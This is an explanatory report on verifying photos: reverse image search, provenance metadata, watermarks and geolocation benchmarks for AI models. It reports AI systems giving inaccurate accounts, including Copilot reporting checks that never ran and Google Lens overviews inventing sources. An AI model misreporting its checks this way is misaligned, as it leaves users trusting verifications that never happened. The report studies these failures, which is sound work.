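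Urbani's scale seems to rate a photo too highly when a search finds no other versions of it. Such a photo gets the second-best of five ratings for provenance if basic checks of shadows and reflections show no manipulation. A video in Bellingcat's 2017 guide would have earned a good rating by this standard. It had more than 45,000 views and was presented as footage of a battle near Svitlodarsk in eastern Ukraine. Searches on its thumbnails returned almost nothing older than the upload in December 2016, so the video looked new. It actually came from a Russian military exercise in 2012, and the best clue was a soldier who was laughing. Even a search that combined a screenshot with the original video's exact title found only the fake.

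### Crops, mirrored copies and different engines

People who reuse old footage often alter it, sometimes to defeat a search. Mirroring a picture reverses every row of the 64-digit fingerprint, so many digits change unless the scene is symmetrical. Cropping moves everything that remains to a new place in the grid. According to Bellingcat's 2017 guide, fakers presented footage of the 2011 attack on Moscow's Domodedovo airport as footage of the later airport attacks in Brussels and Istanbul. They zoomed in on parts of it, turned it black and white and added false timestamps.

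Mirroring is the easiest of these changes to spot, because any writing in the image appears backwards. In May 2020, some people argued that Derek Chauvin, the police officer who murdered George Floyd, was innocent because his ear in a police photo didn't match the ear in footage of the killing. Bellingcat noticed that the word "Minneapolis" on his arm patch was reversed in the image from the footage. Someone had mirrored that image, so people were comparing a left ear with a right one. A searcher who suspects mirroring can flip the picture back and search again in seconds.

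Searching for part of a picture can also help. Snopes' *A Guide To Performing Reverse Image Searches* uses a test picture of the boxers Muhammad Ali and Manny Pacquiao together. A search returned a photo with Ali in the same pose, which suggested that someone had combined two photographs. A model with a search tool and the ability to edit images could search for the whole picture, then a mirrored copy, then each main figure separately.

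The engines themselves differ, and investigators routinely try several. Citizen Evidence Lab's *How to* (2020), a guide to reverse image search for human rights work, tells researchers not to limit themselves to Google. The main differences, as the guides describe them, are these:

| Engine | Strengths | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Finds articles that used the photo, and can restrict results to a range of dates | Can't sort results by date |
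| Yandex | Large database; finds faces and flipped images | Ranked first in 2019, but that ranking is old |
| Bing | Can search for a selected part of the picture | Behind Yandex in the same ranking |
| TinEye | Sorts results by date, so the oldest copy is easy to see | Smaller database; looks for exact duplicates; may miss Instagram |

The ranking comes from Aric Toler's 2019 comparison for Bellingcat. Pixel Envy's *A Comparison of Bing, Google, and Yandex Reverse Image Search Engines* quotes his verdict that Google's search "isn't very good", and adds that Google failed to identify an image from its own Street View. Jhaveri wrote in March 2026 that much of Toler's guide remains relevant. But the search engines may have changed a lot in seven years, so it would be unwise to choose one for a chatbot based on that ranking alone.

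Reverse image search also has practical limits. Bellingcat's toolkit entry *TinEye* lists a free allowance of 100 searches a day and 300 a week, which a busy chatbot would use up in minutes. It also recommends images of at least 300 pixels in each dimension, so a small thumbnail may fail where the full picture would succeed. Browser extensions can send one picture to several engines, but Bellingcat's *Search by Image* warns that an extension may need an update when an engine changes how it handles image queries. A model with a similar tool could easily mistake a broken connection for an empty result, unless the tool reports the two differently.

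### Searching for words instead of pixels

Most of the chatbots that the Tow Center tested in August 2025 searched for a description of the picture instead of its fingerprint. This led OpenAI's o4-mini-high to mistake the earthquake-damaged house in Morocco for a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv, Ukraine. According to CJR, the description "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. The two rooms would look different side by side, but a short description leaves out the details that distinguish them.

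Searching for the caption's words is even riskier. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Information Verification* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system built around GPT-4o for a contest with 50 news items, most of them war footage. The system searches Google for keywords from each item's title and description and collects the top ten results. GPT-4o then compares these pages with each other and with frames from the video, and a person checks the final report.

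One test item was a video that supposedly showed Russian soldiers at a captured command post near the Ukrainian town of Lyman. The search returned a Wikipedia article on the battle for the town and a Russian news agency's report from May 2022, among other pages. These pages would have come up whatever the video showed. The system labels the date a "consensus" if the sources agree to within a month, but agreement about when Russian troops took a town doesn't establish when or where someone filmed this clip. Similarly, a search for "Porto flood" will find pages about floods in Porto, which a model could easily take as support for the false caption.

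Keyword searches sometimes find footage that reverse image searches miss. The Russian exercise video that the image search missed was the first result for the Russian words for "training exercises" and "night". A search for "airport explosion" led to the Domodedovo footage faster than experimenting with screenshots. In these cases, the investigator guessed what a faker looking for usable footage would have typed, rather than searching for the caption. Each result was only a candidate, which the investigator could compare with the suspicious video before accepting it.

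A chatbot can follow the same procedure, searching with the image first, then with words if that finds nothing, and opening any candidate to compare it with the user's picture. That comparison would probably have prevented o4-mini-high's Kharkiv mistake. If a picture has no earlier copy online, as with a bystander's photo of something happening now, the chatbot may have to rely on searching with a description of its visible clues. CJR found that most of the chatbots could read out-of-focus text in a photo of a protest in Los Angeles, which helped them find the exact location.

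### The summaries above Google Lens results

Google Lens, an image search tool, sometimes places an AI-written summary, called an AI overview, above the matching pictures. This summary in effect replaces the fourth stage of the search, in which a person reads the dates and captions. Full Fact tested these overviews in August 2025 with stills from misleading videos it had already debunked (*Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, 2025). For at least ten clips, the overview failed to identify inauthentic content or made false claims about what the image showed.

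In four cases it repeated the false caption from social media. It described a crowd on a beach that appears to be in Goa, India, as people on "Dover Beach" in England, in line with viral posts about asylum seekers. It identified a plane taking off from Heathrow in May 2024 as the Air India jet that crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025.

Google reproduced some of the errors but blamed the search results instead of the overviews. It said the search had found posts that paired the right picture with false information, and the overview drew on them. In a Ghanaian case that fits this explanation, the fact-checking outlet GhanaFact traced false statements in a Lens overview about an August 2025 helicopter crash to a news site that had reused an older image without labelling it. In such a case, the search works properly because it finds the picture, and the mistake is trusting a recent caption without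 looking for an older copy.

Google's explanation doesn't cover everything Full Fact found, though. Two stills from moments apart in the same video game clip produced different overviews. One described an anti-rocket gun, and the other described the launch of a SpaceX rocket. It is hard to see how one false caption could have led to both. Full Fact also got different overviews when it repeated the same search. Full Fact doesn't say how many clips it tried, so the ten failures can't be used to calculate an error rate.

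The problem was still there three months later. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) reports that Lens overviews presented the AI-made picture of the injured man as a scene from the attack. One overview described it as a still from a BBC report and linked to a BBC article that didn't contain it. Others attributed it to a television series or a police training exercise. This time, Google responded that users can report errors with a "thumbs down" button.

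No later test of the Lens overviews seems to be public, so we can't say whether they have become more accurate, but they have become harder to avoid. *Google Images Results With Lens To AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the Lens button in Google's image results now takes users into a follow-up query with an AI Overview or with AI Mode, Google's conversational search. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of AI Overviews in general, in which one claim in nine had no support in the cited sources. That study didn't look at Lens, where the more common problem may be that the source supports the claim but is wrong.

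Users are better off scrolling past the summary to the matching pages and looking for the oldest. Developers who connect a chatbot to an image search can similarly give the model the matched pictures, links and dates without any AI-written summary. Otherwise the chatbot may repeat another model's mistake and cite the search as evidence.

### Routing by rule, with a person in charge

Software can also help choose the checks while leaving the conclusions to a person. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example, the Verification Assistant, from the University of Sheffield and the news agency AFP. It is part of a browser extension for journalists and fact-checkers that has more than 140,000 users.

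The user submits a web address or uploads a file. For a web address, the software extracts the page's text, pictures, videos and links and sends them to several services at once. One service compares each picture with the Database of Known Fakes, a collection of claims that trusted organisations have debunked, and displays a warning if it finds a similar image. This is a small reverse image search in which every match comes with a fact-checker's verdict, so the user doesn't have to work out the answer from dates and captions. But it can't detect a fake that nobody has debunked yet.

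When the user clicks on a picture or video, the assistant lists tools that suit that type of media. For images, these include a magnifier, a metadata reader, forensic filters, text recognition, a synthetic image detector, a location estimator and a reader for signed provenance data. For videos, they include tools for extracting key frames and detecting deepfakes. The user decides which tools to run and how to interpret the results. So a fixed rule matches tools to the type of media, and no language model decides whether a check is necessary.

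A fixed rule has clear advantages over a chatbot's judgment. It offers the same tools every time, and it can't skip the metadata reader because a picture looks convincing. The assistant also doesn't report checks that never ran, as Copilot did with the earthquake photo.

There is little evidence, however, that the assistant improves verification. Milner and colleagues surveyed 72 people at a fact-checking conference, who gave it 3.56 out of 5 for overall satisfaction. They also held sessions in which journalists and fact-checkers tried it on real material, mainly to improve the design. Neither the survey nor the sessions measured how often users reached the right answer with and without the assistant. The assistant received 18,106 requests in 2025, few for an extension of that size, so most users presumably rely on its other tools.

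The software failed to extract the page in 30.82% of requests, either because the address was wrong or because the site blocked access. Uploading the file avoids this failure but loses the caption and account name, which the investigator needs for later steps. A chatbot that receives only a link to a social media post can fail in the same way, and it should tell the user if it couldn't open the picture.

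The rule is also crude because it depends on the type of file, not the question. Someone who uploads the flood photo gets the same list, including the synthetic image detector, as someone who uploads a suspicious portrait.

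## What do metadata, Content Credentials and watermarks prove?

The Verification Assistant's metadata reader and its reader for signed provenance data examine information stored alongside the picture. A watermark test examines the pixels, but only for a signal that a generator put there on purpose. All three checks look for a record left in the file, so a positive result can be much stronger evidence than a judgment by eye. But many files in circulation have lost their records or never had any, and in those cases the checks prove very little.

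### EXIF metadata

Cameras and phones write EXIF data into each photo file, usually the camera model, date and time, and exposure settings, and sometimes the GPS coordinates. A metadata reader displays this data and may also show which editing program last saved the file. But nothing protects the data from editing, and free software can change the date or coordinates in seconds. The date can also be wrong by accident if the camera's clock was set incorrectly.

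How much an EXIF date proves therefore depends on who would gain by changing it. Suppose the user has the original file of the flood photo captioned "Porto, yesterday", and its EXIF date is three years old. The caption's writer had no reason to make the photo look older, so the date is fairly good evidence against the caption. An EXIF date of yesterday would be much weaker evidence for the caption, because a careful faker would have changed the date to match.

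Most users won't have the original file. Social platforms usually remove EXIF data, so its absence is not a sign that an image is fake. A screenshot is a new file, and any date in its metadata is the date of the screenshot. A model with a metadata reader could easily mistake that for the date of the photo.

### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which drew on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes their basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to produce them in October 2023, and many image generators now attach them too. Signing and checking work roughly like this:

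1. The camera or program writes its statements, for example that it captured the picture at a certain time, or that an AI model generated it.
2. It computes a hash of the file, the same kind of code that investigators use to show that nobody has altered a saved copy, and adds this to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. Nobody can feasibly produce the signature without that key, but anyone can check it with a matching public key.
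4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that the public key belongs to Leica, say, or OpenAI. Checking tools usually display this signer as the "issuer" of the manifest.
5. Later, the checking software recomputes the hash, tests the signature, and looks up whether the certificate traces back to an authority on a trust list.

The hashes no longer match if someone has repainted part of the picture, and the signature fails if someone has rewritten the statements. The trust list protects against someone creating a new key and their own certificate in Leica's name. C2PA also runs a certification scheme, which *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes as verifying that generators, checking software and certificate authorities follow the specification.

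If a file passes every step, the signer really did make the attached statement about it, but the statement can still be false or misleading. Google Cloud tells its customers that C2PA doesn't sort media into real and fake, and that even an AI-generated image counts as "authentic" if valid credentials describe how it was made. If someone uses a signing camera to photograph an AI-generated image of a flood on a screen, the camera correctly records that it took a photograph at that moment. The unaltered file has a valid signature even though the flood never happened.

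According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), C2PA guarantees only the detection of changes to the credentials and to certain parts of the file. The signer can leave a range of bytes out of the hash, and some exclusion is unavoidable because a manifest can't contain its own hash. If ordinary metadata falls within the excluded range, someone can change it without breaking the signature. A model therefore shouldn't assume that valid credentials protect the file's EXIF date.

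A failed Content Credentials check doesn't prove deception. Google Cloud warns that validation will fail after any change made with software that doesn't support C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials. A picture editor can therefore break an authentic news photo's credentials just by cropping it in an old program.

### A camera that signed a fake

In September 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he converted the picture into Nikon's raw format and grafted it onto a file from a second camera that had no C2PA feature. He then used the signing camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, and the camera signed the result. The signed file was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph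 of a screen.

The cryptography worked. The hash matched and Nikon's certificate was genuine, but the camera had signed a false statement about where the pixels came from.

The damage was also hard to repair. Nikon first suspended the service, but according to PetaPixel, this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued. Revocation works only if the checking software checks whether a certificate has been revoked, and according to heise online's *Photo news*, some checking sites continued to accept the falsified images. A chatbot connected to such a site would have told users that the pug photo came from a Nikon camera.

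Horshack's exploit took technical skill and two cameras, and he made it public, so it is weak evidence that false signatures are common. But it shows that a model should name the signer ("This file was signed with a Nikon certificate as a photo taken by a camera") instead of telling the user that the photo is real.

### How a watermark works

An invisible watermark changes the picture slightly in a pattern that a detector can recognise. A simple textbook version adds a small amount *e* to the brightness of about half the pixels, chosen at random, and subtracts it from the rest. Using the same pattern, the detector subtracts the average brightness from each pixel's brightness, reverses the sign where the pattern subtracted *e*, and averages the results over all *n* pixels. This gives about 0 for an unmarked picture and about *e* for a marked one, with a random error of about *σ*/√*n*, where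 *σ* is how much brightness varies across the picture.

Suppose *e* is half a brightness level out of 255, far too little to see, and *σ* is 50. In a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the random error is 0.05, so the mark is ten times larger than the error and easy to detect. If someone crops the picture to 100 by 100 pixels, the error rises to 0.5, as large as the mark itself, and the detector can no longer tell whether the mark is there. SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of this simple sum, but it also needs enough image content. Google says its check may be inconclusive in some cases, including very simple images and very small edits.

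Because the watermark is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot, which usually destroys Content Credentials. Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking team with early access to Google's detector, found SynthID in a screen capture of a fake weather report. Rijo cites a Google DeepMind paper in which a version of SynthID for outside partners had a detection rate of 99.72% under the worst of the alterations tested, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images. The next best method's detection rate was 83.37%. These are the developer's own figures, and the mark can be harder to detect in everyday copies. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) found that Google's detector missed the mark in a photo of a screen showing a Google-made image. It also reports that, in Reuters' testing, Meta's detector, which looks for a different watermark, missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

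A watermark carries less information than a manifest. It shows that a certain company's AI processed the file, but often not when, with which model or how much the AI changed. This mattered in September 2025, when five British news outlets published pictures of earthquake damage in Afghanistan. Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025) reports that Google Lens labelled two of them "made with Google AI". Hany Farid, a forensics researcher at Berkeley, called the watermark "highly compelling" evidence that AI had generated or edited the images. After looking at the watermark in more detail, he thought they were probably entirely AI-generated. Full Fact did not rule out that parts of them showed real damage.

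The same ambiguity could help someone discredit an authentic photo. If someone sharpens a real photo of a flood with an AI editor, the new copy may carry a watermark even though the flood happened. A model that treats "watermark detected" as "fake" would wrongly dismiss it. An older copy without the watermark would help show that the photo is authentic, which is another reason to run a reverse image search.

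### What survives an upload

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested how four platforms handle metadata, Content Credentials and watermarks (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They made 17 photorealistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and checked each file for these signals. Fifteen files carried signals that software could read. The researchers then posted the files, waited 24 hours, recorded which posts had an AI label, and downloaded copies where the platform allowed it.

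| Platform | Uploads labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |

Most of the original signals were gone from the downloaded copies, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could detect, which were presumably SynthID watermarks. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the metadata and Content Credentials of the files it had labelled, and some YouTube downloads also contained C2PA data, but none of the four platforms seems to have preserved the original credentials reliably. The test covered 17 files and one account per platform, so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern suggests that a watermark test is the more useful check for a picture saved from social media.

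A missing platform label is also poor evidence that a picture is authentic. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined posts found through keywords such as "flood" and "war", and identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as genuine. Only 14 of them had a platform label.

An AI-generated picture may lack a label even though its generator marked it correctly, partly because platforms read different signals. In March 2026 the publication Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, and even the best two labelled only 67%. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, inferred from the results that Instagram read a plain metadata field but not C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest read both, but recognised OpenAI's manifests and not Google's more complex ones.

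### One response from OpenAI's API

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to its images in 2024. On 19 May 2026, it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it would add SynthID watermarks as well, and opened a web page where anyone can check an image. On 31 July, it extended both to audio and released the Content Provenance API, which lets other companies' software run the same checks. A developer could give a chatbot this API as a tool.

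OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the guide for developers, contains a sample response for an image, with one result for each signal:

| Field | C2PA result | SynthID result |
|---|---|---|
| `outcome` | `detected` | `not_detected` |
| `validation_state` | `trusted` | no such field |
| `issuer` | OpenAI OpCo, LLC | no such field |
| `model` | `gpt-image` | `null` |
| `generated_at` | 27 July 2026, 18:34:12 UTC | `null` |

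The file has a manifest in which OpenAI states that its image model generated the picture, but the watermark test found nothing. These results are compatible, because the watermark may never have been there or something may have weakened it. The C2PA result is enough on its own to attribute the picture to OpenAI. The API returns no overall verdict, so the model has to combine the two results itself.

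The `validation_state` field has four possible values, including `valid` and `trusted`. The guide doesn't explain how these two differ, but in the C2PA standard, a manifest is "valid" if it passes the technical checks and "trusted" if its signer also traces back to the trust list.

| State | Meaning | What a model can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| `trusted` | The manifest passes and the signer is on the trust list | The named signer made these statements about this file |
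| `valid` | The manifest passes the technical checks | The statements match the file, but the signer's identity is less certain |
| `invalid` | At least one check failed | Nothing reliable from the manifest, and no proof of fakery |
| `not_present` | The file has no available manifest | Nothing about where the picture came from |

The `outcome` field is `detected` only if a trusted or valid manifest names OpenAI as the issuer and records that AI generated the content. If a user uploads a picture from Google's Gemini with its credentials intact, the outcome should be `not_detected`, although the same result may give the state as `trusted` and the issuer as Google. A model that looks only at the outcome could tell the user that there is no sign of AI, even though Google's signed credentials record that AI generated the picture.

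OpenAI warns developers that a `not_detected` result doesn't prove that a person made the content, or even that OpenAI's tools didn't. The metadata may be gone, the watermark may be too weak, or the picture may come from another company's model. According to OpenAI's help page on provenance signals, the signals also don't cover API output from models that the company will soon retire, including gpt-image-1.5. That generator made some of the fake dispute photos that models mostly missed by eye in Tan and colleagues' test, and a provenance check might not have caught them either.

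A request can also fail because the file is unsupported or the developer has exceeded the rate limit. The API then returns an error code, which a model shouldn't report as a check that found nothing. OpenAI raises the limits only for public-interest work such as fact-checking and research. Commercial fraud prevention doesn't qualify, so an insurer checking thousands of claim photos would have to stay within the default limits.

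### Google's SynthID Detector

Google gave its SynthID Detector to selected testers in May 2025 and opened it to everyone on 7 October 2026, the date of *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as the companies whose watermarks the Detector covers, with Apple to follow soon. Adopting SynthID doesn't automatically put a company on that list. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, had adopted the watermark, but the list doesn't include it.

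The Detector reports whether it found a watermark and marks the segments of a video or audio file that contain one. In very rare cases, it can give a positive result for a file that nobody watermarked, according to Rijo's summary of the site's FAQ. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

The wider coverage matters because fakes of one event can come from different generators. After Spain won the 2026 World Cup, fake pictures of the footballer Lamine Yamal with a Palestinian flag spread. Full Fact's *AI images of Spain’s Lamine Yamal celebrating World Cup win* reports OpenAI watermarks in some and a Google watermark in another. Someone using only one company's checker would have missed some of the fakes.

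The site bans bulk checking by software. Google offers organisations a separate API for its test, but according to InfoQ they had to register for early access. A developer who wants to cover both OpenAI and Google may need access to both companies' APIs and a general reader for Content Credentials.

### What Gemini and ChatGPT check on upload

The Gemini app checks an uploaded image for Google's SynthID watermark and for Content Credentials. According to Google's help page, the credentials must follow version 2.2 or later of the standard, and Gemini may reject them if they come from a product that isn't on C2PA's list of conforming products. Gemini also can't read credentials that an app stores online instead of in the file.

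Gemini doesn't recognise OpenAI's watermark. If a user uploads one of the OpenAI-made pictures of Yamal, saved from a social network that removed its credentials, Gemini's watermark and credentials checks will probably both find nothing. When Google introduced the feature, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) explained that Gemini would look for Google's watermark and also "use its own reasoning". So the user may still get a judgment by eye, in an answer that also mentions a check.

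OpenAI directs people who want to check a file to the separate web page or the API, and its help page doesn't mention any check inside a ChatGPT conversation. So a user who uploads a picture to ChatGPT and asks whether it is AI-generated should assume the answer is a judgment by eye, unless ChatGPT reports a specific check. Judging by eye may explain why, in The New York Times' tests, ChatGPT failed to recognise a fake it had just made.

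### The Kashmir protest picture

In autumn 2025, a picture of men marching with flags and torches circulated during deadly protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. The news agency AFP determined that it was made with Gemini. But both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot called it a genuine image of the protest (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, *AI's blind spot*, 21 November 2025).

Gemini probably couldn't check for Google's own watermark when AFP tested it. Google added the SynthID check to the Gemini app on 20 November, one day before the story appeared. AFP doesn't date its tests, but they almost certainly took place earlier. Nobody has published a log of what Gemini did, so we can't completely rule out that it ran a check and missed the watermark. Copilot probably couldn't check for it either, because Google's Detector was still open only to selected testers.

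Google Lens had been showing the "made with Google AI" note to ordinary users since at least September, when Full Fact used it on the Afghan pictures. So Google had a test that could probably have settled the question, but hadn't connected it to the chatbot that people were asking. There may also have been a visible clue, because Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking organisation, noticed a diamond resembling Gemini's logo in the corner of what appears to be the same picture.

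AFP's other main example is similar. Google's AI Mode called a picture of the former Philippine lawmaker Zaldy Co in Portugal authentic, although its creator had used Google's image generator. In November, Kohli and Richardson announced that Search, which includes AI Mode, would get SynthID checks later. VERA Files (2025), a Philippine fact-checking group, had debunked the picture in October without a watermark test. It used a reverse image search to find the Facebook group where the picture first appeared, along with the prompt that had produced it.

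These cases are good evidence that a chatbot can't recognise its own company's images by eye, but they don't show that watermark checks fail. By August 2026, Soch Fact Check could use Gemini to check a video that supposedly showed people firing at police in Kashmir. The check detected a SynthID watermark in the first ten of the clip's 15 seconds.

### What a hit and a miss are worth

A positive watermark test is much more informative than a negative one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people submit 10,000 images, half of them AI-made, and 60% of the AI-made images carry a watermark that the test covers. The test detects 95% of these watermarks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of unmarked images.

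Of the 5,000 AI-made images, 3,000 carry a mark, and the test detects 2,850 of them. It also wrongly detects a mark in two of the 2,000 unmarked AI-made images and in five of the 5,000 authentic photos.

| Result | AI-made | Authentic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark found | 2,852 | 5 | 2,857 |
| No mark found | 2,148 | 4,995 | 7,143 |

A hit raises the chance that the image is AI-made from 50% to about 99.8% (2,852 in 2,857). A miss lowers it from 50% to only about 30% (2,148 in 7,143).

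A better test would hardly help, because 1,998 of the 2,148 AI-made images it missed have no mark to find. Even if the test found every mark, an image with no detected mark would still have about a 29% chance of being AI-made. Wider use of watermarks would help much more, lowering that chance to about 13% if 90% of AI-made images carried a mark. The EU's AI Act may increase that share. It has required providers of generative AI to mark their output since August 2026, with a grace period until early December for systems already on the market.

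But people who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no watermark. If only 10% of the fakes in some category carry a watermark, failing to find one lowers the chance that an image is fake from 50% to only about 47%. If a model tests a suspicious war photo and finds no watermark, it should therefore tell the user that the result is almost no evidence that the photo is real.

The probability that a flagged image is AI-made also depends on the assumptions. If only 1% of the submitted images were AI-made, it would fall from 99.8% to about 85%. The example also assumes that no authentic photo carries a mark. If the owners of 2% of the authentic photos had touched them up with an AI tool that adds one, the test would flag about 100 of the 5,000 authentic photos instead of five, and about 3% of all hits would be real scenes with some AI editing. A model's safest wording after a hit is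 that an AI tool generated or edited at least part of the image.

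## When can a model name the place in a photo, and when must it be checked on a map?

Even a photo without metadata contains evidence of where it was taken. Investigators use this evidence to find the place, a process called geolocation, in two steps. They first propose a place from clues such as signs, road markings, plants and buildings. They then confirm it by matching fixed features, such as the bend of a road or the outline of a ridge, to satellite or street-level images of that exact spot. AI models have become very good at the first step, but the location is verified only after the second.

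### From a clue to a confirmed spot

Radu Casapu won the 2025 world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where Google Street View images come from. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how he worked out where a picture of a country road was taken. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that resembled eucalyptus narrowed the location to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia.

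That is a good proposal, but Galicia has thousands of roads. To confirm the spot, an investigator would search satellite images for a road that bends the right way past a house in the right position, then compare the details at street level, which would give coordinates that others can check.

Like a detector's flag, a map match is weak evidence if false matches are common, so the matched features need to be distinctive. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) describes an AI agent that gave one unclear scene a 60% chance of being Johannesburg, 30% Pretoria and 10% Durban, and then sent it for web and map checks. Suppose the agent finds a matching street in Pretoria. If it would find such a match 80% of the time when the photo is from Pretoria and 2% of the time when it isn't (both figures are invented), the match raises the probability of Pretoria from 30% to 94%. But if the match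 is just a road beside a sports field, which most cities have, the false-match rate might be 60% instead of 2%, and the probability would rise only to 36%.

The map can be wrong too. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that someone had hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of fake trees. Images from other providers showed the buildings.

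### What shadows can settle

Shadows mainly help with the time of a photo. On level ground, a post of height *h* casts a shadow of length *h* / tan *α*, where *α* is the sun's angle above the horizon. That angle follows from the latitude *φ*, the sun's declination *δ* (the latitude where it stands directly overhead, which runs from 23.4° north in June to 23.4° south in December) and the hour angle *H*, which is 15° for every hour before or after solar noon:

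sin *α* = sin *φ* sin *δ* + cos *φ* cos *δ* cos *H*.

Suppose a user uploads the flood photo captioned "Porto, yesterday" in early December. Porto lies at 41° north, so the sun climbs to only about 26° at noon, and a two-metre post casts a shadow at least four metres long. If a post in the photo has a shadow half its own height, the sun was at about 63°. The sun gets that high in Porto only around midday between about May and mid-August, so the caption is false, whichever town the photo shows.

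The same shadow would also fit a summer's day in northern Italy. It can't give the year either, because the sun returns to almost the same position on the same date every year. Using a known time to find an unknown place is even less precise. All the places where the sun is at a given angle above the horizon at one moment lie on a large circle on the globe, and an error of one degree in the angle shifts that circle by about 111 km.

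The direction of a shadow helps only if the investigator knows which way the camera was pointing. Investigators usually work that out from the map, so they normally identify the place first. *Introduction to Geolocation, Satellite Imagery Techniques & Chronolocation* (Macguire, 2026) describes a Bellingcat training course that teaches geolocation and satellite maps alongside dating by shadows, for example to establish the time of day of an airstrike.

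### How good are the guesses?

In June 2025, Bellingcat ran 500 tests, giving each of 20 models 25 of its staff's unpublished travel photos and using Google Lens as a control. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens, and the other models did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025).

Two months later Bellingcat repeated the test with 24 models, leaving out five photos because it had published them with the June results. GIJN republished the report as *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Google's AI Mode did best. GPT-5 did clearly worse than o4-mini-high, the OpenAI model that had won in June. In one photo of a city street, o4-mini-high identified the street, while GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode named the wrong country. AI Mode was the only model to recognise the beach at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, where a Ferris wheel stands behind the dunes.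 Many older models had chosen Scheveningen, which a picture of the place would have ruled out, because its Ferris wheel is on a pier.

Those rankings are now out of date. Postma and Ramalho's *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (2026) reports Bellingcat's third round, which used 52 unpublished and generally harder photos and accepted only one set of coordinates per photo. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Three other tests from 2026 support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) covers 6,000 Flickr photos, which the models had to locate without tools. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues' *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* used private photos, mostly from Europe. In *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), fact-checkers at the Chinese news site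 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) used ten photos from colleagues' phones.

| Test | Photos | Close answers | Rough answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Mythos Preview) | 6,000 | 23.7% within 1 km | Half within 37 km |
| Postma and Ramalho (leading models) | 52 | At least 10 photos within 1 km | Over half within 25 km |
| Di Gisi and colleagues (Gemini 3 Pro) | 100 | 66% right place or city | 93% right country |
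| 澎湃新闻 (ChatGPT with GPT-6) | 10 | 6 within 1 km | 7 within 25 km |

Anthropic describes its models as approaching superhuman ability, because the best GeoGuessr players have a median error of 151 km. The comparison is loose, since the players could look around Street View scenes, while the models saw Flickr photos. A median error of 37 km from a single picture is still remarkable, but it is far too large to identify the street, and Postma and Ramalho found no model close to perfect at that.

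A low median error can also hide large misses. ChatGPT's median error in the 澎湃新闻 test was only 0.39 km, but three of its ten answers were more than 25 km out. Two less precise but more consistent services scored higher, because the fact-checkers used GeoGuessr's scoring system, which gives almost the same score for an error of 100 metres as for one of a kilometre.

*From Pixels to Places* (2025) found that models were better at locating photos from North America and Western Europe than from underrepresented regions, and did better with city streets and landmarks. Models can also confuse a place with a well-known one of the same name. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both got stuck on a well-known "Stags Head" pub in New Zealand when the one in the photo was in Cape Town. Even photos that look easy can be misplaced. The 澎湃新闻 fact-checkers rated a Los Angeles street with a bus stop sign and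 a landmark building as their easiest picture, but Gemini placed it in Japan.

### Right places, wrong reasons

Users might rely on a model's explanation when deciding whether to trust its guess. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compares such explanations with those of three top players, including Casapu. The players wrote 800 lists of reasons for 500 Street View scenes, usually moving from broad clues to narrow ones. The models then wrote lists for the same scenes.

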